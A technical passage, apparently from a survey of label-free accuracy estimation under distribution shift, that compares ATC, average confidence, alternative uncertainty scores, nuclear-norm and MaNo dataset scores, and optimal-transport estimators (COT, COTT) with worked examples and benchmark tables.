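The benchmark results come almost entirely from neural networks whose calibration worsens under shift. Kivimäki and colleagues instead tested ATC in their simulation, where scores are calibrated by construction. As accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%, AC's estimates remained correct on average, but ATC underestimated accuracy by more at each step.

With the simulation's settings, the threshold on the original data is about 0.80. In the fully shifted data, about 19.4% of the scores lie below it, so ATC estimates accuracy at about 80.6%. This is roughly three points too low and exaggerates the drop in accuracy by about half. As in the worked example, many of the scores that move below the threshold belong to predictions with a good chance of being correct.

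ATC's estimates also varied more from batch to batch than AC's, because a count of inputs above a threshold has the same kind of sampling variance as a count of correct predictions. AC has less variance because it averages the confidences themselves.

Kivimäki and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained seven kinds of classifier, none of them neural networks, on simulated data with easy and hard inputs. In one scenario, the best boundary between the classes was a straight line, and they raised the share of hard inputs from 20% to 60%. For logistic regression, ATC's average error on batches of 500 rose from 1.4 to 6.4 points, while AC's error with calibrated scores stayed near 1. The random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, was an exception. Its calibration worsened under the shift, and ATC's error was 1.9 points, compared with 2.9 for AC.

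Even when a classifier is overconfident, ATC is not always the better choice. In the ring experiment, where the accuracy of logistic regression fell by 28 points, ATC was off by 32.1 points, which is worse than assuming that accuracy had not changed. The model fit the data so poorly that its confidence barely indicated which inputs were hard. ATC can detect a drop in accuracy only if the classifier's confidence tends to fall below the threshold on the inputs it gets wrong.

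The same experiments showed that ATC can be inaccurate when many inputs have the same confidence score. A nearest-neighbor classifier predicts the most common class among the training examples closest to an input and uses that class's share of the vote as its confidence. With five neighbors and two classes, the confidence can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the share of source examples below the threshold may differ greatly from the source error rate. With this classifier, ATC was off by 22.4 points in the straight-line scenario before any shift had occurred.

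Calibration can also create ties. Isotonic regression, which Kivimäki and colleagues used for calibration, often assigns the same value to a range of confidences. For logistic regression in the ring experiment, it almost eliminated the calibration error on unshifted data, but ATC's error on that data rose from 2.0 to 64.6 points. Ties are the likely cause, because if most predictions share one score, the threshold must put them all on the same side. Developers can detect this before deployment by checking whether the share of source examples above the threshold equals the source accuracy.

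## Choosing the uncertainty score

Confidence is the largest of a classifier's K softmax probabilities, so two predictions with the same confidence can differ a lot in the other K − 1. Several alternative scores take these into account. Replacing confidence with another score at least halved ATC's error in some tests and at least doubled it in others.

### Scores for a single prediction

Let p₁, …, p_K be the softmax probabilities for an input and z₁, …, z_K its logits. Four common alternatives to confidence are:

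- Negative entropy, Σ pₖ log pₖ. It is 0 when one class has probability 1 and falls to −log K when all classes are equally probable.
- The margin, which is the largest probability minus the second largest.
- The Doctor score, named after a method for detecting misclassified inputs. It is (1 − g)/g, where g = Σ pₖ² is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the softmax distribution agree. A higher value means a less certain prediction, so its sign has to be reversed for ATC.
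- The energy score, log Σ exp(zₖ), which researchers use mainly to detect inputs from another distribution.

The table compares two predictions over five classes, both with confidence 0.60.

| Score | Close rival: 0.60, 0.37, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | No close rival: 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | More certain prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | Equal |
| Negative entropy | −0.81 | −1.23 | Close rival |
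| Margin | 0.23 | 0.50 | No close rival |
| Doctor | 1.01 | 1.50 | Close rival |

Entropy and the Doctor score rank the first prediction as more certain because it assigns almost no probability to three classes. The margin ranks the second prediction as more certain because its runner-up is far behind the top class.

The energy score is missing from the table because it cannot be computed from the softmax probabilities alone. It depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. For example, adding 3 to every logit raises the energy score by 3 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

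### What AC and ATC need from a score

AC requires a score that can be read as a probability, such as calibrated confidence. Entropy does not qualify, since an average entropy of 0.81 does not correspond to any accuracy. One can still use entropy or another score by fitting a calibration curve on labeled source data, which converts each value of the score into the share of correct predictions at that value. The average of the converted scores then estimates accuracy, but as with confidence, this estimate is biased if the curve changes under shift. MOVAL averages several calibrated scores, which proved more robust than using one.

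For ATC, only the order of the inputs matters, which makes most of the scores equivalent when there are two classes. If the larger probability is p, the other is 1 − p, and the derivative of the entropy with respect to p is

log((1 − p) / p)

With two classes, entropy always falls as the confidence p rises, because its derivative with respect to p is negative whenever p is above 1/2. Maximum confidence and negative entropy therefore put the inputs in the same order, so the same inputs fall below the threshold and the ATC estimates are identical. Garg and colleagues accordingly report a single ATC error for their two-class task of detecting toxic comments. The margin, 2p − 1, and the Doctor score also depend only on p and give the same estimate. The energy score can give a different one, since the logit pairs (3, 1) and (1, −1) produce the same probabilities but have energy scores of 3.13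 and 1.13.

Mean confidence and mean entropy are not equivalent, even with two classes. Predictions with confidences 0.99 and 0.51 have the same mean confidence as two predictions with confidence 0.75, but their mean entropy is 0.37 nats instead of 0.56.

With more classes, confidence and entropy can give very different rankings. In a problem with 1,000 classes, a prediction with confidence 0.6 can have an entropy anywhere from 0.67, if one other class has all the remaining probability, to 3.44, if the other 999 classes share it equally. A prediction split evenly among five classes has a confidence of only 0.2 but an entropy of 1.61, so it can be more certain by entropy than a prediction with confidence 0.6.

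With more than two classes, temperature also affects how confidence ranks inputs, so choosing a temperature for ATC is partly a choice of score. The two predictions in the table have equal confidence at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the one whose top two classes are closer has the higher confidence, 0.46 against 0.38. At temperature 0.5, its confidence is lower, 0.72 against 0.90. A very low temperature ranks inputs by the gap between the two largest logits, much as the margin does, while a very high temperature ranks them by the gap between the largest logit and the average over all classes.

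### Confidence against entropy

Garg and colleagues tested ATC with both scores on 19 combinations of dataset and shift with more than two classes. Before temperature scaling, entropy gave the lower error in all 19. Scaling reduced ATC's error in every case when the score was confidence, but increased it in six cases when the score was entropy. After scaling, entropy gave the lower error in only 12 of the 19.

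*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* repeated the comparison in 2026 with newly trained networks, including some saved partway through training. The table gives ATC's MAE in percentage points. The 2022 figures are after temperature scaling.

| Target data | Confidence, 2022 | Entropy, 2022 | Confidence, 2026 | Entropy, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet: new photographs and drawings | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
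| ImageNet: corruptions | 2.5 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10: corruptions | 4.3 | 3.9 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100: corruptions | 4.8 | 4.9 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| WILDS: satellite images | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| BREEDS Entity-13: unseen subgroups | 10.3 | 6.6 | 10.7 | 8.4 |
| BREEDS Entity-30: unseen subgroups | 14.3 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| BREEDS Living-17: unseen subgroups | 14.5 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
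| BREEDS Nonliving-26: unseen subgroups | 20.1 | 18.3 | 9.7 | 8.9 |

In both studies, entropy did better than confidence on ImageNet's natural shifts and on all four sets of unseen subgroups, but worse on ImageNet's corruptions. Their average errors over all 18 settings of the 2026 study were nearly equal, at 8.45 points for confidence and 8.48 for entropy, so the average understates how much the type of shift matters. On CIFAR-10's corruptions, the errors differed far more between the studies than between the scores, so the choice of networks can matter more than the choice of score.

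One possible explanation is that entropy reacts more strongly than confidence when a shift spreads probability over many classes. ATC usually overestimates accuracy on unfamiliar data, so a stronger reaction would help on unseen subgroups. On ImageNet's corruptions, ATC with confidence was already within about 2.5 points of the true accuracy, and a stronger reaction could make the estimate too low. Temperature scaling of an overconfident network flattens the probabilities and gives unlikely classes more weight in the entropy, which would fit the higher error after scaling. The published averages do not separate overestimates from underestimates, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

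Entropy has done worse when researchers average it. Guillory and colleagues tested a difference of entropies, which replaces mean confidence with mean entropy in the DoC regression. The method needs the regression because a change in entropy does not translate directly into a change in accuracy. Its error on ImageNet's natural shifts was 7.5 points, compared with 5.0 for DoC, and it did no better than DoC-Feat. On ImageNet-A, with regressions fitted on natural shifts, its error was 37.1 points, compared with 29.3 for DoC.

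Guillory and colleagues attribute DoC's advantage to the fact that it uses only the largest probability. Entropy also depends on the probabilities of the unlikely classes, and if corruptions and drawings affect these differently, a line fitted on corruptions can transfer less well to drawings. ATC counts an input with very high entropy as at most one error, but the same input can raise a mean entropy several times as much as an ordinary uncertain input does. This may be why entropy can help ATC but be the worse choice for an average.

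### Vision-language models

CLIP and SigLIP are large models trained on pairs of images and texts. They classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, and their raw scores are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. A softmax of these scores is almost flat. With 1,000 classes, the highest possible confidence is e²/(e² + 999), or 0.7%, so AC on the raw similarities would be meaningless. CLIP divides the similarities by its own temperature, about 0.01, which makes the probabilities usable.

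The method in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that combines a classifier's probabilities with those of such a model has four steps:

1. Choose a temperature for the vision-language model that brings its probabilities on the target data as close as possible to the classifier's.
2. For each input, average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. The result is a reference distribution r₁, …, r_K.
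3. Compute the score Σ pₖ rₖ, which is high if the classifier and the reference favor the same class.
4. Apply a threshold fitted on source data, as in ATC.

If the reference were the classifier's own probabilities, the score would be Σ pₖ², the quantity used to compute the Doctor score. The vision-language model adds information the classifier does not have, so the method can detect some errors the classifier makes with high confidence.

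Replacing CLIP with a random reference raised the average error from 6.5 to 8.1 points, so most of the two-point improvement over ATC came from CLIP's information about the images. The benefit varied widely. Compared with ordinary ATC, the CLIP reference reduced the error from 14.1 points to 3.2 on CIFAR-10's corruptions but raised it from 2.6 to 4.8 on ImageNet's.

A better-calibrated reference model did not reliably produce better estimates. For CLIP, a fixed temperature of 0.01 gave a lower ECE on several datasets than the temperature from step 1, but a slightly higher estimation error (6.6 points). For SigLIP, the model's own fixed scaling gave an error of 5.7 points, compared with 7.3 for the temperature from step 1. The best temperature depended on the reference model, and the study did not determine how to choose that model.

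### The nuclear norm

All the scores so far treat each input separately. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, also looked at how predictions spread over the classes. A classifier that fails under shift often assigns most inputs to a few classes. For four ImageNet networks, they measured how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes on each of the 95 datasets of ImageNet-C. The rank correlation between this evenness and accuracy was above 0.95 for every network. Evenness does not depend on calibration, so it can reveal a failure that does not show in an overconfident network's scores.

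To combine confidence and spread, they put the softmax probabilities of n target inputs into a matrix P with one row per input and one column per class, and compute its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The singular values measure how strongly the rows vary in different directions. If all rows are identical, only one singular value is above zero. Deng and colleagues divide the norm by its largest possible value:

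score = (sum of singular values of P) / √(n · min(n, K))

The table shows the result for 900 predictions over three classes.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Normalized nuclear norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain, 300 in each class | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Certain, 600, 150 and 150 in the three classes | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Certain, all in one class | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Confidence 0.8, rest shared equally, 300 in each class | 0.80 | 0.80 |
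| All classes equally probable for every input | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With balanced predictions of this simple form the norm equals mean confidence. It falls below mean confidence when the predictions concentrate on fewer classes.

Deng and colleagues compared how linearly the norm and other scores relate to accuracy across corrupted datasets. The table gives the average R² for six ImageNet networks, three CIFAR-10 networks and three networks that identify 200 bird species.

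| Measure | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean confidence | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Mean negative entropy | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| ATC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Another of their tests suggests that the advantage comes from including the spread. They took the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the predictions cover the classes evenly, and subtracted the mean entropy of the predictions. On the birds, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.995 with accuracy, compared with 0.885 for mean entropy alone.

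These figures are correlations, not estimation errors. A nuclear norm of 0.8 does not mean 80% accuracy, and converting the score to an accuracy requires a line fitted on labeled shifted datasets, as with DoC. Most of the natural datasets lay close to lines fitted on corrupted datasets. Deng and colleagues report in an appendix that ObjectNet, which varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of its objects, tends to lie off the line because networks confidently misclassify many of its images.

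All the methods also used a softmax temperature of 0.4, chosen because it improved the correlations. This makes the probabilities more extreme, which is the opposite of the usual correction for overconfidence. A fitted line can correct for the inflated scores, but AC without a regression could not.

The nuclear norm assumes that the target classes are roughly balanced. Suppose a pathology network classifies every patch correctly and with certainty, but only 5% of a hospital's patches contain tumor. The norm is then 0.85, compared with 1 for a balanced set, so a line fitted on balanced data would underestimate the network's accuracy. In tests on ImageNet-C, the norm remained reliable when the rarest class had at least 0.4 times as many images as the most common one. Under stronger imbalance, ATC was more stable.

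### MaNo

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, proposed another score for a whole dataset. They convert the logits of each input into K nonnegative numbers qᵢₖ that sum to 1, and compute

score = ( (1/(nK)) · Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖ⁴ )^(1/4)

MaNo's score is also called a matrix norm, but unlike the nuclear norm it does not measure how predictions are spread over classes. It is the fourth root of the average of a separate score for each input, so it would not change if all 900 certain predictions in the earlier table moved to one class. This makes it less sensitive to class imbalance, but it cannot detect a collapse into a few classes.

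Xie and colleagues prove that the score falls as the average Tsallis entropy rises. Tsallis entropy is a family of uncertainty measures set by an exponent, here 4. As the exponent approaches 1, it becomes ordinary entropy, and with an exponent of 2 it is proportional to 1 − Σ pₖ², which appears in the Doctor score. Larger exponents give less weight to unlikely classes. With exponent 4, the two predictions in the first table score 0.148 and 0.130, so the probabilities outside the top class still have a small effect.

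MaNo is more distinctive in how it converts logits into q. The exponential in the softmax magnifies errors in large logits, so when a network appears uncertain on the target data, MaNo replaces exp(z) with the first terms of its series, 1 + z + z²/2. It then subtracts the smallest value from each and divides each result by their sum. For the logits 10, 5 and 0, the softmax gives the first class 0.99, while this version gives it 0.77. The quadratic increases as logits fall below −1, so a class with a strongly negative logit can receive a large value. This version of q is therefore better suited to computing an overall score than to estimating the probability that a prediction is correct.

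MaNo chooses between the two versions by averaging −log p over all inputs and classes, and uses the softmax if the average is above 5. This needs no labels, but it measures how peaked the predictions are rather than whether they are calibrated. With K classes, the average is at least log K, which exceeds 5 when there are more than 148 classes. Under the published formula, a fixed threshold of 5 would therefore always select the softmax on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

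The table gives the R² between each measure and accuracy, averaged over three networks for each dataset. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet contain images in several styles, and Xie and colleagues tested on styles that were not in the training data.

| Target data | Mean confidence | Mean entropy | ATC | Nuclear norm | MaNo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet: corruptions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
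| CIFAR-10: corruptions | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BREEDS Entity-30 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| PACS | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Office-Home | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| DomainNet | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

MaNo's advantage over the nuclear norm was small on corruptions and large on style changes. Much of this advantage came from the new conversion of logits. When Xie and colleagues used the same conversion for the nuclear norm with one network, its R² on PACS rose from 0.61 to 0.85, slightly above MaNo's 0.83. On Office-Home it rose from 0.69 to 0.83, still below MaNo's 0.93. The conversion hardly helped mean confidence, which was already a particularly strong measure for ConvNeXt networks.

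Like the nuclear norm, MaNo needs labeled shifted datasets to convert its score into an accuracy estimate. Xie and colleagues fitted a line relating score to accuracy on ImageNet-C, then applied it to ImageNet-V2 photographs with ten new corruptions. The same line fit MaNo's scores on both datasets, while mean confidence needed a different line for each. This is encouraging for new corruptions, but a change of image style could still require a different line.

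### Matching the score to the task

The choice of score depends first on the number of classes. For a two-class pathology network, replacing confidence with entropy, the margin or the Doctor score cannot change ATC's estimate, so any improvement must come from the logits or from another model. With hundreds of classes, the choice can change the estimate by several points. The evidence then favors entropy for unfamiliar subgroups and new collections of photographs, and confidence after temperature scaling for noise, blur and similar damage.

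Developers cannot use source data to choose the score, because ATC matches the source accuracy with any score that has few ties. If they have labeled shifted data, they can compare the scores on that data, provided its shifts resemble the ones they expect. On ImageNet, a developer who compared the scores only on corrupted images would have chosen confidence, which was the worse score on new photographs and drawings.

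Whole-dataset scores are worth considering when several labeled shifted datasets are available and the target batch is large. The nuclear norm also requires some knowledge of the class proportions. For example, if the share of tumor patches at a hospital varied from week to week, the norm would change even if the network's accuracy stayed the same.

Without labeled shifted data, one can still compute ATC with both confidence and entropy and compare the estimates. If they are 80% and 68%, at least one is off by six points or more, which is a reason to label a sample. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because both scores are computed from the same probabilities, and ATC can count a confident mistake as correct with either score.

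## Optimal transport estimators

The nuclear norm reflects how predictions spread over the classes, but converting it to an accuracy estimate requires labeled shifted data. Confidence optimal transport (COT) also uses this spread but estimates accuracy directly. It assumes that the classes occur in the same proportions in the target data as in the source data, and its accuracy estimate falls when the classifier's predictions do not fit those proportions. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) developed COT's theory and a more accurate version with a threshold, COTT, in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*. Both methods estimate the error rate, which is one minus accuracy.

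### Matching softmax vectors to labels

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. The first distribution consists of n softmax vectors, one for each target input, and the second consists of n labels, each a one-hot vector with a 1 for its class and a 0 for every other class. A matching pairs every softmax vector with one label and uses each label once. The cost of a pair is the largest difference between the two vectors in any coordinate. The optimal matching has the lowest average cost, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

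The earlier three-class prediction had probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If it is paired with the first class, (1, 0, 0), the differences are 0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so the cost is 0.33. The second class would cost 0.76 and the third 0.91. In general, the cost of pairing an input with class y is

cost = 1 − p_y

because the other probabilities add up to 1 − p_y and none of them can exceed their sum. The original version of COT, by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, used half the sum of the absolute differences instead, which gives the same number.

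AC is a special case. Its error estimate is the average of one minus the confidence, which is the transport cost of pairing each input with its predicted class. No other class has a lower cost, since the predicted class has the largest probability. Lu and colleagues conclude that AC's error estimate is the distance from the softmax vectors to the closest possible set of labels, so no matching can give a lower estimate.

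COT uses labels in the source proportions instead. If half the source examples contain tumor, half the labels in the matching are "tumor", whatever the network predicts. COT's error estimate is the average cost of the lowest-cost matching to these labels, so it is never lower than AC's.

Suppose the source has two equally common classes, A and B, and the classifier gives each of four target inputs a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. AC pairs every input with A at a transport cost of 0.1, so it estimates an error of 10%. COT has to match the source class proportions, so it pairs two inputs with A at a cost of 0.1 each and two with B at a cost of 0.9 each. The average cost is 0.5, which gives an estimated error of 50%.

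| True classes of the four inputs | True error | AC's estimate | COT's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two A, two B | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Three A, one B | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| One A, three B | 75% | 10% | 50% |

COT's estimate is exact if half the target inputs belong to each class, too high if three quarters belong to A, and too low if three quarters belong to B.

If the predicted classes occur in the source proportions, the matching can pair every input with its predicted class, so COT equals AC and has the same faults. For example, a network that confidently mistakes every dog for a cat and every cat for a dog would predict both classes in the right proportions, and both methods would estimate an error near zero.

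COT can also be wrong on source data, even with a calibrated classifier. Suppose a disease affects 5% of patients and a model gives every patient a 5% risk. The model predicts "healthy" for everyone and is wrong for 5% of them, which AC estimates correctly. COT has to match 5% of the patients with the label "ill", at a distance of 0.95 from their predictions, which raises its error estimate to 9.5%.

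### Pseudo-label shift

The classes that a classifier predicts are often called pseudo-labels. Pseudo-label shift is the distance between their distribution and that of the true classes on the target data. For one-hot labels, the Wasserstein distance reduces to half the sum of the differences in class shares:

d = ½ · Σₖ |share predicted as class k − true share of class k|

If a pathology network predicts tumor for 75% of patches but only 50% contain tumor, d is ½ · (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. At least a quarter of its predictions must then be wrong, because even if it finds every tumor, a quarter of all patches are healthy ones it labeled as tumor.

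The general proof also uses a matching. Matching each input's predicted class with its true class gives pairs that differ exactly when the prediction is wrong, so the fraction of differing pairs is the true error. Since d is the smallest such fraction over all matchings between predicted and true classes, d ≤ true error.

The bound is close to the true error when most mistakes go in one direction, but loose when they offset each other. For example, on a test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs, a network that swaps the two labels has a pseudo-label shift of zero and an error of 100%.

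Lu and colleagues found that on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the absolute confidence gap rose strongly with pseudo-label shift, while COT's error depended much less on the shift. This fits the finding by Deng and colleagues that failing networks spread their predictions less evenly over the classes. However, Lu and colleagues have only empirical evidence, not a theorem, connecting miscalibration with pseudo-label shift. A classifier can also be badly miscalibrated without any pseudo-label shift, as in the cats and dogs example.

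### What COT guarantees

If the class proportions are the same in the source and target data, COT's error estimate is at least half the pseudo-label shift:

COT's error estimate ≥ d / 2

The proof combines two facts. At least a fraction d of the inputs must be paired with a class other than the predicted one, because the proportions of the predicted classes differ from those of the labels by d. Each of these pairs has a transport cost of at least 0.5, because only the most probable class can have a probability above 0.5.

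No larger multiple of d is a lower bound on COT's error estimate for every classifier. Suppose there are two equally common classes and four inputs. The classifier gives two inputs probabilities of 1 and 0 and the other two 0.51 and 0.49, so it always predicts the first class and d is 0.5. COT pairs the two certain inputs with the first class at a cost of 0 and the other two with the second class at a cost of 0.51 each. The average cost is its error estimate, 25.5%, which is barely above d/2.

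AC has no such guarantee. If a network confidently predicts tumor for every patch, AC's error estimate can be close to zero even when half the patches are healthy. COT's estimate would be close to 50%. But COT's guarantee doesn't limit how far it can underestimate the error, because the true error can be much larger than d. Lu and colleagues describe half the pseudo-label shift as COT's worst underestimate, which is correct only if the true error equals d.

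The guarantee does not require calibration, but COT's accuracy still depends on it. In the first paper, Lu and colleagues calibrate the classifier on source data and warn that COT underestimates error when the classifier is overconfident. In the extreme case where every softmax vector is one-hot, COT's estimate is the difference between the predicted and source class proportions, so it omits mistakes that offset each other.

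### When the source proportions are wrong

If the class proportions differ between source and target, COT compares the predictions with the wrong labels. Let ℓ be the distance between the two sets of proportions, measured in the same way as d. Using source instead of target proportions changes COT's estimate by at most ℓ, and the guarantee weakens to

COT's error estimate ≥ d / 2 − ℓ

This is worthless once ℓ reaches half of d. False alarms, the opposite error, may be more common in practice. Suppose half the source patches contain tumor but only 5% of a hospital's patches do, and the network classifies all of them correctly with full confidence. COT has to pair 45% of the patches with the wrong class, each at a transport cost of 1, so it estimates a 45% error when the true error is zero.

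Lu and colleagues consider it natural to assume that class proportions stay nearly constant under most real shifts. This assumption is easier to defend for benchmarks than for hospitals, where the share of patches with tumor depends on which patients are referred and which tissue is scanned. One could estimate the target proportions first, but *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) found that on single-cell data, where the measurement process had also changed, three standard estimators achieved only 5 to 18% of the benefit of knowing the true proportions.

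### COTT

COT averages the costs, and Lu and colleagues observed that this average is often too low under large shifts. Even when a network is mostly wrong, many inputs still have a cost near zero. COTT therefore counts high costs instead of averaging them, just as ATC counts confidences below a threshold:

1. Match the softmax vectors of labeled source examples, held out from training, to labels in the source proportions.
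2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of these examples with a cost of at least t equals the source error.
3. Match the target inputs to labels in the source proportions. The estimated error is the share of inputs with a cost of at least t.

The ten source patches used to illustrate ATC had an error rate of 20%, and a confidence threshold of 0.75 separated the two least confident patches from the rest. If the number of patches predicted to contain tumor equals the number that do, every patch can keep its predicted class. Each patch's cost is then one minus its confidence, so 0.25 is a suitable cost threshold.

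Suppose the network classifies eight patches from a new hospital. With two classes, the best matching gives the "tumor" labels to the patches with the highest tumor probabilities, so no special algorithm is needed.

| Tumor probability | Cost of predicted class | Label in COT | Cost in COT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | Tumor | 0.02 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | Tumor | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Tumor | 0.05 |
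| 0.92 | 0.08 | Tumor | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Healthy | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | Healthy | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | Healthy | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Healthy | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.13 | | 0.23 |

AC estimates an error of 13% and COT 23%. Only one patch has a confidence below 0.75, so ATC estimates 12.5%. Two patches have a matching cost above 0.25, so COTT estimates 25%. If half the patches contain tumor, the network has predicted tumor for two patches too many, so the true error is at least 25%, and only COTT's estimate is that high.

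Every input paired with a class other than the predicted one has a transport cost of at least 0.5. If the threshold is 0.5 or lower, COTT counts all of these inputs as errors, so its error estimate is at least the full pseudo-label shift when the class proportions are unchanged. With many classes, the threshold can be higher than 0.5, and this lower bound is then not guaranteed.

Fitting the threshold also makes COTT's estimate match the error on source data, apart from ties. In the example of the disease that affects 5% of patients, any threshold between 0.05 and 0.95 gives the correct estimate of 5%, while COT gives 9.5%.

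### Computing time and sample size

The time general-purpose solvers take to find the best matching grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Lu and colleagues split large test sets into random batches of at most 10,000 inputs and average the estimates. A batch of 10,000 took them about ten seconds.

Small batches cause a different problem, because their class proportions vary by chance. Suppose a perfect and fully certain classifier labels 100 random inputs from 100 equally common classes. On average, about 37 classes will be missing from the batch. The matching still includes one label for each missing class, and assigning that label to an input has a transport cost of 1, so COT estimates an error of about 37%. The expected estimate falls to about 12% with 1,000 inputs and 4% with 10,000. The effect is smaller for uncertain predictions, because reassigning them has a lower transport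 cost.

Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in the first paper on COT, where they varied the number of test images from 100 to 10,000. COT did poorly with only one or two images per class and best with at least ten. With 1,000 or more images, it was more accurate than ATC, whose error hardly depended on the sample size. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a batch of 10,000 contains only ten images per class, the minimum at which COT did best.

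### Results

Lu and colleagues tested the methods on image and text classifiers after temperature scaling on source data. The table gives the MAE in percentage points, averaged over three training runs. ATC uses negative entropy as its score.

| Target data | AC | ATC | COT | COTT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet: new photographs and drawings | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet: corruptions | 10.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
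| CIFAR-10: new photographs | 6.0 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10: corruptions | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100: corruptions | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| BREEDS Entity-13: unseen subgroups | 29.6 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 5.5 |
| BREEDS Entity-30: unseen subgroups | 27.6 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26: unseen subgroups | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| WILDS: tumor patches from a new hospital | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
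| WILDS: microscope images of cells | 5.2 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| WILDS: product reviews by new reviewers | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| WILDS: online comments (CivilComments) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COT was more accurate than AC in every row, but less accurate than ATC on the unseen subgroups and new photographs. The threshold helped most on the subgroups, where COTT reduced COT's error by 41 to 66%. On new photographs, COTT and ATC were almost equally accurate.

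On WILDS, each of the three methods other than AC gave the most accurate estimates on at least one dataset. On CivilComments, COTT overestimated the classifier's error and did worse than AC. Lu and colleagues attribute this to class proportions that differ between source and target. COT was much less affected, probably because reassigning an uncertain prediction adds little to the average cost, while COTT can count such a prediction as a whole error.

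The tumor patches are a favorable test for both methods because tumor is equally common in the source and target sets. COTT's error of 5.7 points is therefore weak evidence of how accurate its estimates would be at a hospital where tumor is rare.

Lu and colleagues also resampled several of their test sets to change the class proportions slightly. COT or COTT still had the lowest error in all but one of these tests. However, COTT's error on CIFAR-10's corruptions rose from 1.7 to 4.0 points, above ATC's 3.1, so small changes in class proportions can matter when the other sources of error are small.

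### Independent tests

The 2026 comparison in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* largely confirms the ranking. Across its 18 test settings, average error was 12.3 points for AC, 8.5 for ATC with entropy, 7.7 for COT and 6.7 for COTT. On all four sets of unseen BREEDS subgroups, COTT did better than every other method that used no outside model.

COT and COTT did worse than AC on two datasets, which the averages do not show. On shifted versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, AC was off by 2.0 points, COT by 6.0 and COTT by 13.8. On satellite images, AC was off by 4.0 points, COT by 8.0 and COTT by 8.8, while ATC was off by only 2.3. A difference in class proportions would produce errors of this kind, but the cause was not investigated.

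COT also correlates well with accuracy when image style changes. In tests by Xie and colleagues, its R² with accuracy was 0.86 on PACS and 0.89 on DomainNet, well above the values for mean confidence and the nuclear norm and only slightly below those for MaNo. Unlike MaNo, COT needs no labeled shifted data to produce an accuracy estimate.

Rosenfeld and Garg found a smaller advantage for COT. On their image benchmarks, its estimates were off by an average of 6.9 points, about the same as ATC's 6.7. They did not test COTT. COT's estimate of the classifier's error was at least as high as the true error in only 26% of cases, compared with 30% for ATC and 12% for AC. A user who treats COT's estimate as cautious would therefore usually be too optimistic, even though Lu and colleagues call the method "provably conservative" relative to AC.

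Rosenfeld and Garg's own method aims for an upper bound on the error. It trains a second classifier to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. One version of the bound held in 99% of cases but differed from the true error by 15 points on average. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that the bound can fail if training does not find enough disagreement.

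The largest reported advantage for optimal transport comes from a study of radar. Zang and colleagues applied the same two methods, under the names POT and TPOT, to detectors that distinguish ships and buoys from sea echoes. They trained eight detectors, each on data from a single recording period, and tested each on the 70 other periods. To keep the many easy periods from dominating, they averaged the estimation errors within bands of similar true error rate, then across the bands.

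| Number of classes | AC | ATC | COT (POT) | COTT (TPOT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 32.2 | 27.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 31.4 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

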